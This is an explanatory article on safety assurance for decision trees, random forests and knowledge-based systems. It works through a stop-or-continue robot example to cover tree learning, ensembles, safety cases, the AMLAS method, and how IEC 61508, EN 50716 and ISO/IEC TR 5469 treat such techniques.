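# Safety assurance of decision trees, random forests and knowledge-based systems

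## Trees, forests, rule systems and the idea of a safety case

Decision trees, random forests and knowledge-based systems are among the older techniques of artificial intelligence. A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of tests, each usually comparing one input with a threshold. A random forest combines the outputs of many such trees. A knowledge-based system, formerly called an expert system, draws conclusions from knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules. Organisations use such models for some decisions that can injure people if they are wrong, for example in healthcare or air traffic control. Safety assurance is the work, throughout a system's life, of producing justified confidence that it meets its safety requirements.

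### How a decision tree decides

Take a mobile robot that must either stop or continue. It has two inputs: the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 5 metres, and the closing speed *v*, from 0 to 3 metres per second. Its decision tree contains three tests:

- If *d* ≤ 0.5, stop.
- Otherwise, if *v* ≤ 1.0, continue.
- Otherwise, if *d* ≤ 2.0, stop.
- Otherwise, continue.

At *d* = 1.5 and *v* = 1.4 the first two tests fail, the third succeeds, and the robot stops. Each end point of the tree is called a leaf and holds one output.

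Every possible input can be drawn as a point in a rectangle, with distance *d* on the horizontal axis and speed *v* on the vertical axis. The first leaf covers the strip from *d* = 0 to *d* = 0.5 at every speed, and there the robot stops. To the right of the strip, a band covers all speeds up to *v* = 1.0 and distances out to 5 metres, and there the robot continues. Above the band are two blocks. The robot stops in the nearer one, which extends to *d* = 2.0, and continues in the farther one. These four boxes are the tree's leaf regions. A leaf region is the box-shaped set of inputs that end in the same leaf and so get the same output. The boxes never overlap and together they fill the rectangle, so each input has exactly one output. The robot stops in 30 per cent of the rectangle's area and continues in the rest. A point exactly on a threshold belongs to the side with the ≤ sign, which matters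 because a requirement can fail on a boundary.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define a tree in just this way. For them it is a function *t* that splits the input space into *k* disjoint sets and assigns one output to each:

$$t(x) = y_i \quad \text{whenever } x \in X_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

A perfectly balanced tree of depth *D* has 2^*D* leaves, so ten levels of tests give 1,024 leaves. The sets are boxes only because each test uses a single input. Some learning methods instead put a threshold on a weighted sum of inputs, which gives slanted boundaries, but the common software packages use single-input tests.

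### How an algorithm learns a tree

An algorithm can learn those thresholds from data. In *Decision trees*, a review of roughly four decades of work, Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023) trace the prominence of trees in machine learning to the 1980s, when computer scientists and statisticians developed popular learning programs more or less in parallel, of which ID3 and CART are the best known. The programs differ in detail but share one procedure, recursive partitioning. The algorithm starts with a table of labelled records, chooses the most informative test, splits the records by the outcome, and repeats this on each part.

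"Most informative" needs a number. For labels such as stop and continue, a common choice is entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of records is:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of records with label *k*. A set with only one label has entropy 0, and an even mix of two labels has entropy 1. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each part weighted by its size. Other programs use Gini impurity, the chance that two records drawn at random (with replacement) carry different labels. When the output is a number, variance does the same job.

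Suppose that an engineer has logged ten situations for the robot, five of which called for a stop. The entropy is 1. Three candidate tests compare as follows (the records are invented):

| Test | Records that pass | Records that fail | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* ≤ 0.5 | 3 stop | 2 stop, 5 continue | 0.40 |
| *v* ≤ 1.0 | 2 stop, 3 continue | 3 stop, 2 continue | 0.03 |
| *d* ≤ 2.0 | 5 stop, 3 continue | 2 continue | 0.24 |

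The algorithm chooses *d* ≤ 0.5. The three records that pass are all labelled "stop", so that branch is finished. For the seven that fail, *v* ≤ 1.0 has a gain of 0.29 and *d* ≤ 2.0 a gain of 0.17, although *v* ≤ 1.0 had almost no gain a step earlier. Splitting on *v* ≤ 1.0 separates out three records, all labelled "continue". The test *d* ≤ 2.0 then separates the last four perfectly, which completes the robot's tree.

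Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it picks the best split at each step without looking ahead. The resulting tree may not be the smallest possible. Finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. The usual splitting criterion also does not account for danger, so a wrong "continue" at 0.6 metres counts the same as one at 4 metres.

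The learning program must also decide when to stop splitting. A branch with only one label left needs no more splits, but it is often better to stop earlier, because small groups of records can mislead. Blockeel and colleagues point out that when three records with mixed labels remain, a yes-or-no test unrelated to the label still has a one in four chance of splitting them perfectly. The tree would then contain a rule that reflects luck, a fault called overfitting. Learning programs therefore leave very small groups unsplit, or they grow a large tree and prune it afterwards. Researchers have compared splitting measures and pruning methods for decades without finding one of either that is best in every case.

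### Forests and boosted trees

A single tree is sensitive to chance variation in its training records, and the standard remedy is an ensemble of trees. To build a random forest, the learning algorithm draws a random sample of the records with replacement for each tree, and considers only a random subset of the possible tests at each split. This makes the trees differ, so their individual mistakes partly cancel when their predictions are combined.

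The forest then combines the trees' outputs, which is usually described as voting but can also be done by averaging. In the definition that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use, the forest averages the outputs, and a classifier picks the class with the highest average probability. The two methods can disagree. If three trees put the probability of "stop" at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, a vote goes two to one for continuing, while the average is 0.57 and the robot stops. Anyone assuring a forest therefore needs to know which method the software uses.

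Boosted trees are trained one after another, each to correct the error left by the sum of the earlier ones. The model adds up their leaf values. For example, the same robot could use two small boosted trees, separate from the tree above. The first contributes +0.6 if *d* ≤ 1.5 and −0.4 otherwise; the second contributes +0.5 if *v* > 2.0 and −0.1 otherwise; the robot stops when the sum is above zero. At 3 metres and 2.5 metres per second the sum is +0.1, so the robot stops, although the distance tree alone would have let it continue. Boosted trees are usually shallow, with depths between 2 and 10, and their predictive power comes from combining many of them.

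Once training is over, forests and boosted trees have nearly the same form, and the term tree ensemble covers both:

$$f(x) = p\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{B} t_b(x)\Big).$$

Here *B* is the number of trees and *p* is a final processing step. For a forest, *p* divides the sum by *B*. For boosted trees, *p* leaves the sum unchanged or turns it into probabilities.

An ensemble's output is constant within each region where one box from every tree overlaps. Twenty-five trees with four leaves each have 4^25 combinations of leaves, about 10^15. Most of these combinations are impossible because their boxes do not overlap, but the rest are still too many for a person to read through, unlike the four rectangles of a single tree.

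### Systems built from written rules

In a knowledge-based system, the content comes from people. An expert, or an engineer who has interviewed one, writes the rules, and a general-purpose program called an inference engine applies them to the facts of the case. The robot's rules might run as follows:

- If the closing speed is above 1.0, the approach is fast.
- If the approach is fast and the distance is at most 2.0, a collision is near.
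- If a collision is near, stop.
- If the distance is at most 0.5, stop.
- If no rule has concluded "stop", continue.

Given *d* = 1.5 and *v* = 1.4, the engine applies the first rule and records a new fact, that the approach is fast. This fact triggers the second rule, whose conclusion triggers the third. Working from facts to conclusions is called forward chaining. An engine can also chain backward. It starts from a possible conclusion, such as "stop", looks for rules that would establish it, and checks whether their conditions hold.

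These five rules give the same output as the robot's decision tree at every point of the rectangle. An algorithm chose the number 1.0 in the tree because of ten records, whereas a person chose it in the rule base and may be able to give a reason, though that person may have left the company. The rules also name intermediate ideas, such as a fast approach, that the tree lacks.

The structure of a hand-written rule set does not prevent mistakes. Two rules written in different years can reach opposite conclusions about the same situation, and some situations may match no rule at all. Neither problem can occur in a decision tree, because its leaf regions cannot overlap or leave gaps.

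### Why these models still matter

Trees remain in use largely because so much data comes in tables, with one row per case and one column per measurement. For a long time they were both the most accurate and the most convenient choice for such data. As late as 2023, Blockeel and colleagues wrote that tree ensembles were generally acknowledged to be more accurate than neural networks, at least on tasks that did not require extracting the relevant features from raw images, sound or text.

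That claim is now dated. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Boosted trees were "still strong contenders", but neural networks had caught up when researchers gave them enough computing time and combined several versions of each. The newer competitors are tabular foundation models, large neural networks that train once on many tables, typically synthetic ones, and then predict values in a new table by taking its labelled rows as input. By November 2026 these models led the TabArena leaderboard, ahead of tuned tree ensembles, according to *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026). Neuralk-AI develops such models, but the leaderboard is public and independent groups maintain it.

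This kind of leaderboard counts wins but ignores their size, and other comparisons are less one-sided. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran untuned models on 3,030 datasets. On the 1,815 small enough for TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model, boosted trees came first on 31.6 per cent, conventional neural networks on 33.9 per cent and TabPFN on 34.5 per cent. Trees did best where the input columns had lopsided distributions, which makes sense because a threshold test depends only on the order of the values. The version of TabPFN tested is older than the models that now lead, so trees might well do worse in a rerun with newer models.

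*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful comparison for safety work, because it covers more than random splits of one pool of records. The tabular foundation models matched or beat the best alternative on 70 per cent of the 142 datasets. They fell behind tuned trees and tuned conventional networks on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, and also when predicting for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers also build tabular foundation models, so they had no obvious motive to find those weaknesses.

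The case for trees is easier to make on speed. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, timed predictions on 153 datasets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, took 1.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor core, while the foundation models took between 151 and 1,275 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. CatBoost was less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.876 against 0.908 for the best foundation model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The work comes from a company, Lexsi Labs, and used a single run per configuration. The abstract describes the CatBoost baseline as tuned, but the description of the experiments gives fixed settings with no tuning for each dataset, so the accuracy gap may be overstated. The difference in speed is too large for these details to matter. A robot closing at 3 metres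 per second covers less than 4 millimetres in 1.2 milliseconds and about 45 centimetres in 151 milliseconds.

A model's size also affects how easily it can be assured. The robot's tree has three thresholds and four outputs, and an engineer can check each one. The larger of the two Seldon models with published weights has about 213 million parameters, and its predictions also depend on the table of examples supplied with each query. Tree ensembles fall in between. The CatBoost baseline had 300 trees of depth 6, which allows up to 19,200 leaves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani chose to study tree models because their simple structure makes systematic analysis possible, but warned that such analysis may still be infeasible for large ensembles.

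### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

Being easy to analyse is not the same as being safe, and safety engineers keep several terms apart here. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. For the robot, one hazard is that it keeps driving towards a person when it no longer has room to brake. A safety requirement is a condition that the system must satisfy so that an identified hazard does not arise, or stays acceptably unlikely. The robot has this one:

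**The robot must stop whenever *d* ≤ 1.0 and *v* ≥ 0.8.**

In a real project, the two numbers would come from braking tests, sensor delays and the weight of the load, but here they are given. The requirement defines a box within the rectangle of inputs. Showing that the tree outputs "stop" everywhere in that box requires a proof that covers every point, not just a sample. A robot that never moved would meet this requirement, so designers need other requirements to keep the machine useful.

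Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's method relies on this kind of translation. If engineers can trace a safety requirement to a property of inputs and outputs, they can use a proof of that property in an argument that the system is safe. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also caution against proving only the properties that researchers favor. One is robustness, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes by no more than a stated amount. Another is that outputs stay within a stated range. A model can have both properties and still be dangerous. For example, a robot that always continues is perfectly robust because its output never changes, even when it should stop.

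The document that holds such an argument is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, take their definition from the British Ministry of Defence: a safety case argues step by step, and backs with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. They wrote about the most capable general-purpose AI, but the definition is older than that and applies to any system. It has four parts, which are easy to fill in for the robot:

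- **Objectives** are the results to establish, such as an acceptably low rate of collisions with people.
- **The argument** explains why the available facts are enough to establish them.
- **Evidence** might include a proof about the tree, braking trials and sensor measurements.
- **Scope** sets the conditions under which the argument holds, for instance indoor use on a dry floor with a load below a stated weight.

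The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough, because it describes the work but does not show that the resulting system is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or manager uses it to decide whether the system may go into service.

Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had meant complying with detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that those rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that a case can create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly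 consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare.

The safety case has to cover the robot's sensor as well as the tree, because even a flawless proof about the tree would apply only to the values of *d* and *v* that reach the software. If a person stands 0.9 metres away but the sensor reports 1.4, the requirement as written does not apply to the reported input, and the robot may drive on.

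## How a safety case is built for a tree model

A safety case also has to deal with the many faults that studying the tree would not reveal, such as a misreading sensor. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for working through these faults in order. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If a team finds a problem at a later stage, it goes back to an earlier one.

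The method is mainly for models that, like the robot's tree, learn from labelled records and do not keep learning in use. Nobody trained the robot's five hand-written rules, so a safety case for them would need other evidence in place of the data and learning stages, such as a record of who wrote each rule and why.

### The shape of the argument

AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. Each claim is a goal. A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one, and the branching continues until a piece of evidence can settle each goal directly. Other boxes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for choosing a strategy. Written out as a list, the top of the robot's diagram might look like this:

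- **Goal 1:** The tree meets its safety requirement indoors, on a dry floor, with a load below the stated weight.
  - **Assumption:** The hazard analysis produced the right requirement.
  - **Strategy:** Argue first about the development of the tree, then about its deployment.
  - **Goal 2:** The tree outputs "stop" whenever *d* ≤ 1.0 and *v* ≥ 0.8. **Evidence:** a proof and test results.
  - **Goal 3:** The requirement still holds when the tree runs on the robot. **Evidence:** trials and monitoring records.

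A team can turn such a diagram into a pattern by leaving the details blank, so that other teams can fill them in for their own systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives patterns for the stages of AMLAS and warns that reusing an argument can be dangerous when it does not suit the new system. A finished diagram also does not show how strong the evidence at the bottom is.

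*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full process to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and reports 34 items of evidence. That is a lot of documentation for a tree with three thresholds, and most of it is about things other than the tree.

### Scoping and requirements

In the first stage, engineers decide which safety requirements the model must meet, given the rest of the system. For instance, if the robot had a bumper switch that cut the motor on contact, the tree's requirements might be less strict.

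Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. They start with how many signs per 1,000 miles the car could acceptably miss, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames it gets of each and how much room it needs to brake. From this they derive a requirement that the car detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement keeps the chance of a false detection below 1 per cent per frame, because braking for no reason could cause a rear-end collision. The robot could also be hit from behind if it stops for no reason while another robot is following it down a corridor, and its one requirement does not cover that.

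The claim at this stage is that the tree meets its allocated requirements in the environment described. The evidence consists of descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the tree's role. The claim assumes that the requirements are the right ones, which the safety case for the whole robot has to support. A missed hazard therefore undermines the safety argument for the tree. For example, if the load can topple when the robot brakes hard, every correct "stop" could be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to analyse the model's outputs and report any new kind of failure to the people doing the hazard analysis. This might reveal the toppling hazard, but probably not a glass door that the sensor cannot detect.

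*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) is stricter on this point because its template treats hazard identification as a claim that needs its own support. The template also includes a separate argument that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid under an accepted principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. This gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. Completeness is still hard to show, because there may be hazards nobody has thought of.

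In the second stage, engineers translate the allocated requirement into one that they can check on the model. They claim that the translation preserves its meaning, and they support this with expert review or with a simulation of a system that obeys the translated requirement. Suppose that the original requirement was not to hit a person standing in the robot's path. The distance needed to stop is

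$$s = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. With invented figures of 0.2 seconds and 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.32 metres at a speed of 0.8 metres per second, but 2.85 metres at its top speed of 3. A robot that began braking at exactly 1.0 metre would meet the translated requirement at top speed and still hit the person. A simulation of fast approaches would expose the mistake. A proof about the tree would not, because the tree could meet the wrong requirement perfectly.

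The robot's safety requirements are easy to translate into requirements on the model because its inputs are already in metres and metres per second. The stop-sign detector works on pixels, so Paterson and colleagues have to turn a requirement to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position into a score that partly reflects how well boxes on an image overlap, and then show that a good enough score guarantees that accuracy. The robot's advantage comes from its inputs rather than the tree, so a small neural network with the same two inputs would have it too.

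AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements. Hawkins and colleagues use the term broadly, to mean that the model keeps performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the robot, the team might require a stop even when the sensor overestimates the distance by 5 centimetres, so the tree would have to output "stop" at any reported distance up to 1.05 metres. A safety engineer can judge whether 5 centimetres is enough. By contrast, Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee that an image classifier tolerates a change of 0.06 in its pixel values reveals little about how it will perform in rain.

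### Data and learning

The claim for the data stage is that the records are good enough to build and check the model. They should be relevant to where the model will be used, complete across the conditions expected there, accurate in their measurements and labels, and suitably balanced between kinds of case. The evidence is a log of how the team collected and processed the records, and checks on each property.

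The robot's ten records would not pass, because bands of half a metre and half a metre per second divide the rectangle into 60 cells, and ten records can fill at most ten of them. The leaf that outputs "continue" for fast approaches beyond 2 metres covers 40 per cent of the rectangle but is based on only two records. The tree's output doesn't reveal this, but an engineer can find it by counting the records behind each leaf. This check can't be done on a neural network, which has no leaves.

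Coverage gets harder to achieve as the number of inputs grows. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 road signs under seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Records can also come from the wrong population. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of whose training data came from men. A tree trained on those patients would have had the same weakness.

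AMLAS divides the records into development data, internal test data and verification data, and withholds the verification data from the developers. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model until it passed those particular cases without fixing the underlying fault.

In the learning stage, the team must justify its choice of model and settings, and the process that led to them. It must also show that the model meets the requirements on the internal test data. The evidence is a development log and the test results. Hawkins and colleagues use trees and forests as an example of a justified choice because these models have given excellent results in medical prognosis and, when they have few inputs, let clinicians understand the basis for a decision.

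For the robot, the team would record in the log why two inputs are enough and why it chose a particular maximum depth, minimum leaf size and splitting measure. Information gain may be hard to defend as the splitting measure because it treats all mistakes alike. Overfitting can also defeat the claim, as can choosing among candidate trees by accuracy alone if the most accurate tree makes its few mistakes close to people.

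### Verification and deployment

Verification must show that each requirement holds on inputs not used in development. The evidence can be tests, a mathematical proof or both, and verification should be sufficiently independent of the developers. For one small tree, the proof only requires comparing each leaf region with the box in the requirement.

The robot's tree fails this check. At *d* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.9 it outputs "continue" where the robot is required to stop. It makes the same error throughout the corner from 0.5 to 1.0 metres and from 0.8 to 1.0 metres per second. This corner covers less than 1 per cent of the rectangle, so a hundred test points drawn evenly at random would all miss it slightly more than half the time.

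After the failure, the team needs to check the data before it trains another tree. The tree fits all ten records perfectly, so any record in that corner must be labelled "continue", which would contradict the requirement. The team needs to find out whether the log has such a record or has no record there at all.

According to Paterson and colleagues, formal verification does not yet scale to neural networks of the size that many industrial applications use, so a small tree has an advantage. But a proof depends on two further claims, that the formal property captures the requirement and that the mathematical model matches the software. For example, a proof that assumes a forest uses majority voting does not apply to software that averages probabilities.

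The deployment claim is that the requirement still holds once the tree runs on the robot, and continues to hold in use. Trials in realistic situations provide part of the evidence. The rest comes from monitoring the assumptions behind the case and preparing a safe response for when one fails. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a human driver when the light drops below the level the developers assumed.

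Ordinary software faults can also make this claim false. If a sensor update switched from metres to centimetres, a person at 0.9 metres would appear as *d* = 90, and a robot approaching at 1.4 metres per second would continue. A check that *d* lies between 0 and 5 would catch the error, but the tree does not contain one, so somebody has to add it.

### Where the tree helps

A small tree makes it much easier for the team to verify a stated property completely and to trace any output to the tests that produced it. If the robot drives towards someone, an investigator can take the logged values of *d* and *v*, follow at most three tests and find the thresholds responsible. With a forest of 300 trees, the investigator has 300 paths to follow and may find that many thresholds each contributed a little.

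The tree is much less help in judging whether the list of hazards is complete, the requirement is right or the records represent actual use. These questions are about the world outside the model, so they are as hard to answer for a tree as for a neural network. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, which examines a system that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation, similarly concludes that explanation methods can supply valuable evidence for a safety case but are not sufficient to assure safety.

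### Published patterns and cases

Most published patterns for machine learning are for models that are harder to read than a tree. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It replaces the three datasets with plans for training, testing and verification. Its example is a simulated wheeled vehicle much like the robot. The vehicle must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, and must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means a collision risk of at most 10 per cent, but the wording is ambiguous.

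For perception, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gauerhof on detecting pedestrians at crossings. It also lists applications of such methods to the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo driving system and to the SMIRK emergency brake. Its own patterns are for arguing that a car that takes instructions in ordinary language rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Imrie and colleagues report that Salay and colleagues instead analysed the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 and proposed changes to accommodate machine learning.

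There does not appear to be a complete public safety case for a decision tree or random forest on its own. The nearest example is Ozturk's doctoral thesis from York, *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (2025). Ozturk used records from 69,075 adults with type 2 diabetes to predict their risk of a heart attack, with a system that combined a random forest, a neural network, a naive Bayes classifier and a support vector machine. Ozturk started from the two ways a prediction can be wrong, identified ten possible causes and derived safety requirements from them.

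The thesis is most useful on the limits of human oversight. A false alarm is likely to prompt a review, and the doctor can overrule it, but a false reassurance may prompt no review. Oversight is therefore weakest for the error that can let a heart attack go unprevented.

Ozturk also describes a related experiment, on a different dataset, that shows how much the data stage matters. Accuracy fell from 0.915 with no values missing from the main inputs to 0.745 with 20 per cent of the body-mass-index values missing. The safety case covers only data management and model development, so a hospital would still need an argument for deployment.

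Safety cases for trees may be lacking partly because researchers have concentrated on systems for which older methods no longer worked. Laher, Brackstone and Reis (2022), in *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare*, observe that healthcare regulation was meant for traditional software, whose behaviour is largely rule-based. A small trained tree looks much like such software, although its thresholds come from data.

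### What recent work adds

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a safety case as a versioned document. Each round of design or testing updates the case, and each version links every risk to the control that addresses it and to the evidence that the control works. The paper proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties check the case, and that a registry store the approved versions.

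They mainly have generative AI in mind, and only some of their reasons apply to trees. Developers of large models often discover capabilities after training, and outside suppliers can change a model without notice. The robot's tree has two possible outputs and stays the same until somebody replaces the file. But its surroundings can change. If a new floor coating lengthens the braking distance, the safety case is out of date even though the tree is the same.

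*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for a safety case that considers the social setting as well as the technical system. For the robot, that might include whether the people who share a corridor with it know when it will stop, and whether anyone consulted them before it arrived.

### The risk of false confidence

Nancy Leveson argues that a safety case can create false confidence, which is a serious objection to all of these methods. A team trying to show that its system is safe will naturally look for supporting evidence, and can easily mistake a complete diagram for a sound argument.

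In Ozturk's thesis, an analysis of the model ranked serum sodium, diastolic blood pressure and urine albumin as the most influential inputs, whereas clinical guidelines list cholesterol and high blood sugar among the modifiable risk factors. Ozturk first treats the difference as a possible risk, because the model may rely on unexpected inputs. A page later, Ozturk says the inputs' contributions match medical knowledge and counts this in the model's favour. Either reading is defensible, but the result is weak evidence for the model if it would have counted as support whichever way it came out.

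Independent review is one remedy. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical models, ranging from separate data to separate teams or organisations. Another is to record counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, next to the claims they threaten. Yu and colleagues note that several research groups have tried using large language models to generate defeaters. The robot's list would include the failing corner and the faulty distance reading. A better tree can remove only the first. A defeater should stay open until the team answers it, narrows the scope of the case or keeps the robot out of service.

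Neither remedy is complete, because a reviewer with the same training as the developers may overlook the same hazard, and a list of defeaters contains only those somebody thought of. Review also works better when the reviewer can redo the analysis. An outsider can check the robot's four leaf regions by hand in a few minutes, but for a large forest has to trust a proof tool or run a second one.

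## What standards and regulators ask of older techniques

A reviewer of the robot's safety case also has to know which published standards the tree must meet. Most functional safety standards are based on a process in which engineers write down requirements, break them into smaller ones and write code for each, so that anyone can trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. Hand-written rules fit this process fairly well, but a learned threshold does not, even in a small tree, because it comes from data.

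### The entry in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Part 3 covers software, and its tables rate techniques at each level, from highly recommended to not recommended. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it to the assessor.

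The 2010 edition is neutral about AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. The standard's entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a table of design features for detecting and surviving faults, along with error-detecting codes and graceful degradation. Read literally, it covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system. The robot's tree decides when to stop and does not correct faults, so it would fall outside the entry, although a cautious assessor might apply the rating anyway.

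The entry's title appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, the international technical report on AI and functional safety. According to a note beside the title, the entry is under review for future editions.

### Railway software

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the European standard EN 50716, which replaced two earlier software standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. Its entry is broader, covering "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" with no mention of fault correction. The rating is "not recommended" at all four SILs and neutral at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1.

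An annex gives four reasons, all of them about machine learning:

- Training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- The structure of trained software is not visible, so nobody can tell how much of it the tests have covered or analyse it without running it.
- The model only approximates the intended function, and it is hard to check that it has learned the right one.
- Small changes to an input can flip the output, because the model captures correlations and not causes.

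The first reason applies fully to a tree trained on ten records. The third does too, since the robot's tree fits every record and still breaks its requirement in one region of the input space. The fourth applies less clearly, because a tree's output can flip at a threshold, but an engineer can list every place where this happens.

The second reason is wrong for a small tree. Four test inputs, one for each leaf, exercise every path through it, and path coverage is one of the measures that CENELEC highly recommends at SIL 3 and SIL 4. However, all four tests could pass without revealing the faulty corner. A test at the edge of the requirement, at *d* = 1.0 and *v* = 0.8, would expose it, and CENELEC highly recommends tests at boundary values from SIL 1 upwards.

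The same standard also highly recommends decision tables at every SIL as a way of modelling software. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, and the robot's tree converts into one without any loss:

| | *d* ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 < *d* ≤ 2.0 | *d* > 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* ≤ 1.0 | stop | continue | continue |
| *v* > 1.0 | stop | stop | continue |

The same function can therefore be highly recommended or not recommended, depending on whether an engineer derived it from the requirements or an algorithm learned it from data. There is some reason for this distinction, because an engineer who had to defend the middle cell of the top row would probably notice that it lets the robot continue at a distance of 0.8 metres and a speed of 0.9 metres per second. Copying the learned tree into a table without examining where its numbers came from would change only how the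 function is documented.

The term "artificial intelligence" in the entry plausibly includes hand-written rule bases, but none of the four reasons is about rules that people write. A developer might handle a rule base under the part of EN 50716 on systems configured by application data, where general software runs with data specific to one installation. The inference engine would be the general software and the rules would be the data. Functional testing of the data is then mandatory, and formal proof of its correctness is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The standard does not state this interpretation, so a developer would want the assessor's agreement early.

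CENELEC does not plan to make the entry less restrictive. In April 2026 it sent out a draft amendment for comment by 26 June. The draft, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part, adds guidance but no new technical requirements. It explains that less restrictive provisions would be premature because safety-critical fields still lack mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI.

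The draft clarifies that the table with the AI entry applies to the architecture of functions that run in service, not directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. This could matter for trees because an engineer could use a learning program to suggest thresholds without triggering the "not recommended" rating, provided that the engineer then justifies and programs them in the ordinary way. The learning program would still have to meet the separate requirements for tools. The draft also keeps its warnings about trained software in service, so it would be hard to justify putting an unexamined tree on a train by calling it "application data".

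### How TR 5469 sorts uses and technologies

TR 5469 classifies AI separately by what it does in relation to the safety function and by whether existing safety standards can be applied to it. A single rating for all AI could not distinguish a four-leaf tree from a large neural network, or an emergency stop from a maintenance reminder. While TR 5469 was still a draft, Egawa and Mariani (2022) reported in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that the ISO/IEC group writing it worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

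The answer to the first question is a usage level. The robot examples here are invented:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions | The tree orders the robot to stop |
| A2 | Part of that system, but makes no automatic decisions | A forest reports that a distance sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program suggests stopping thresholds, which an engineer checks and programs |
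| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A learning program suggests when to light a warning lamp for a human operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A forest sets the cruising speed, and so how often the emergency stop has to act |
| D | Outside it and separated so that it has no effect | A forest schedules battery charging on another computer |

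At levels A to C the model must finish learning before it goes into service. Only at level D may it keep learning.

The answer to the second question places a technology in one of three classes, which matter at levels A to C but make no difference at level D. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot meet those standards completely, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. Class III technology has no accepted route because no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

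TR 5469 does not place particular products, so where the three models of interest fall is a matter of reasoning from its text.

**The fixed small tree** is at level A1 if it orders the stop. It could reach Class I, but being small is not enough. TR 5469 allows for parameters that an algorithm learned and people then analysed and verified, and says that existing standards can apply once validated engineering knowledge supports the result. For the robot, someone would have to explain the thresholds 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 in terms of braking distance and sensor delay. Nobody can do that at present, because at least one is wrong. If the team corrects the tree and justifies each number, the tree will be very close to conventional software.

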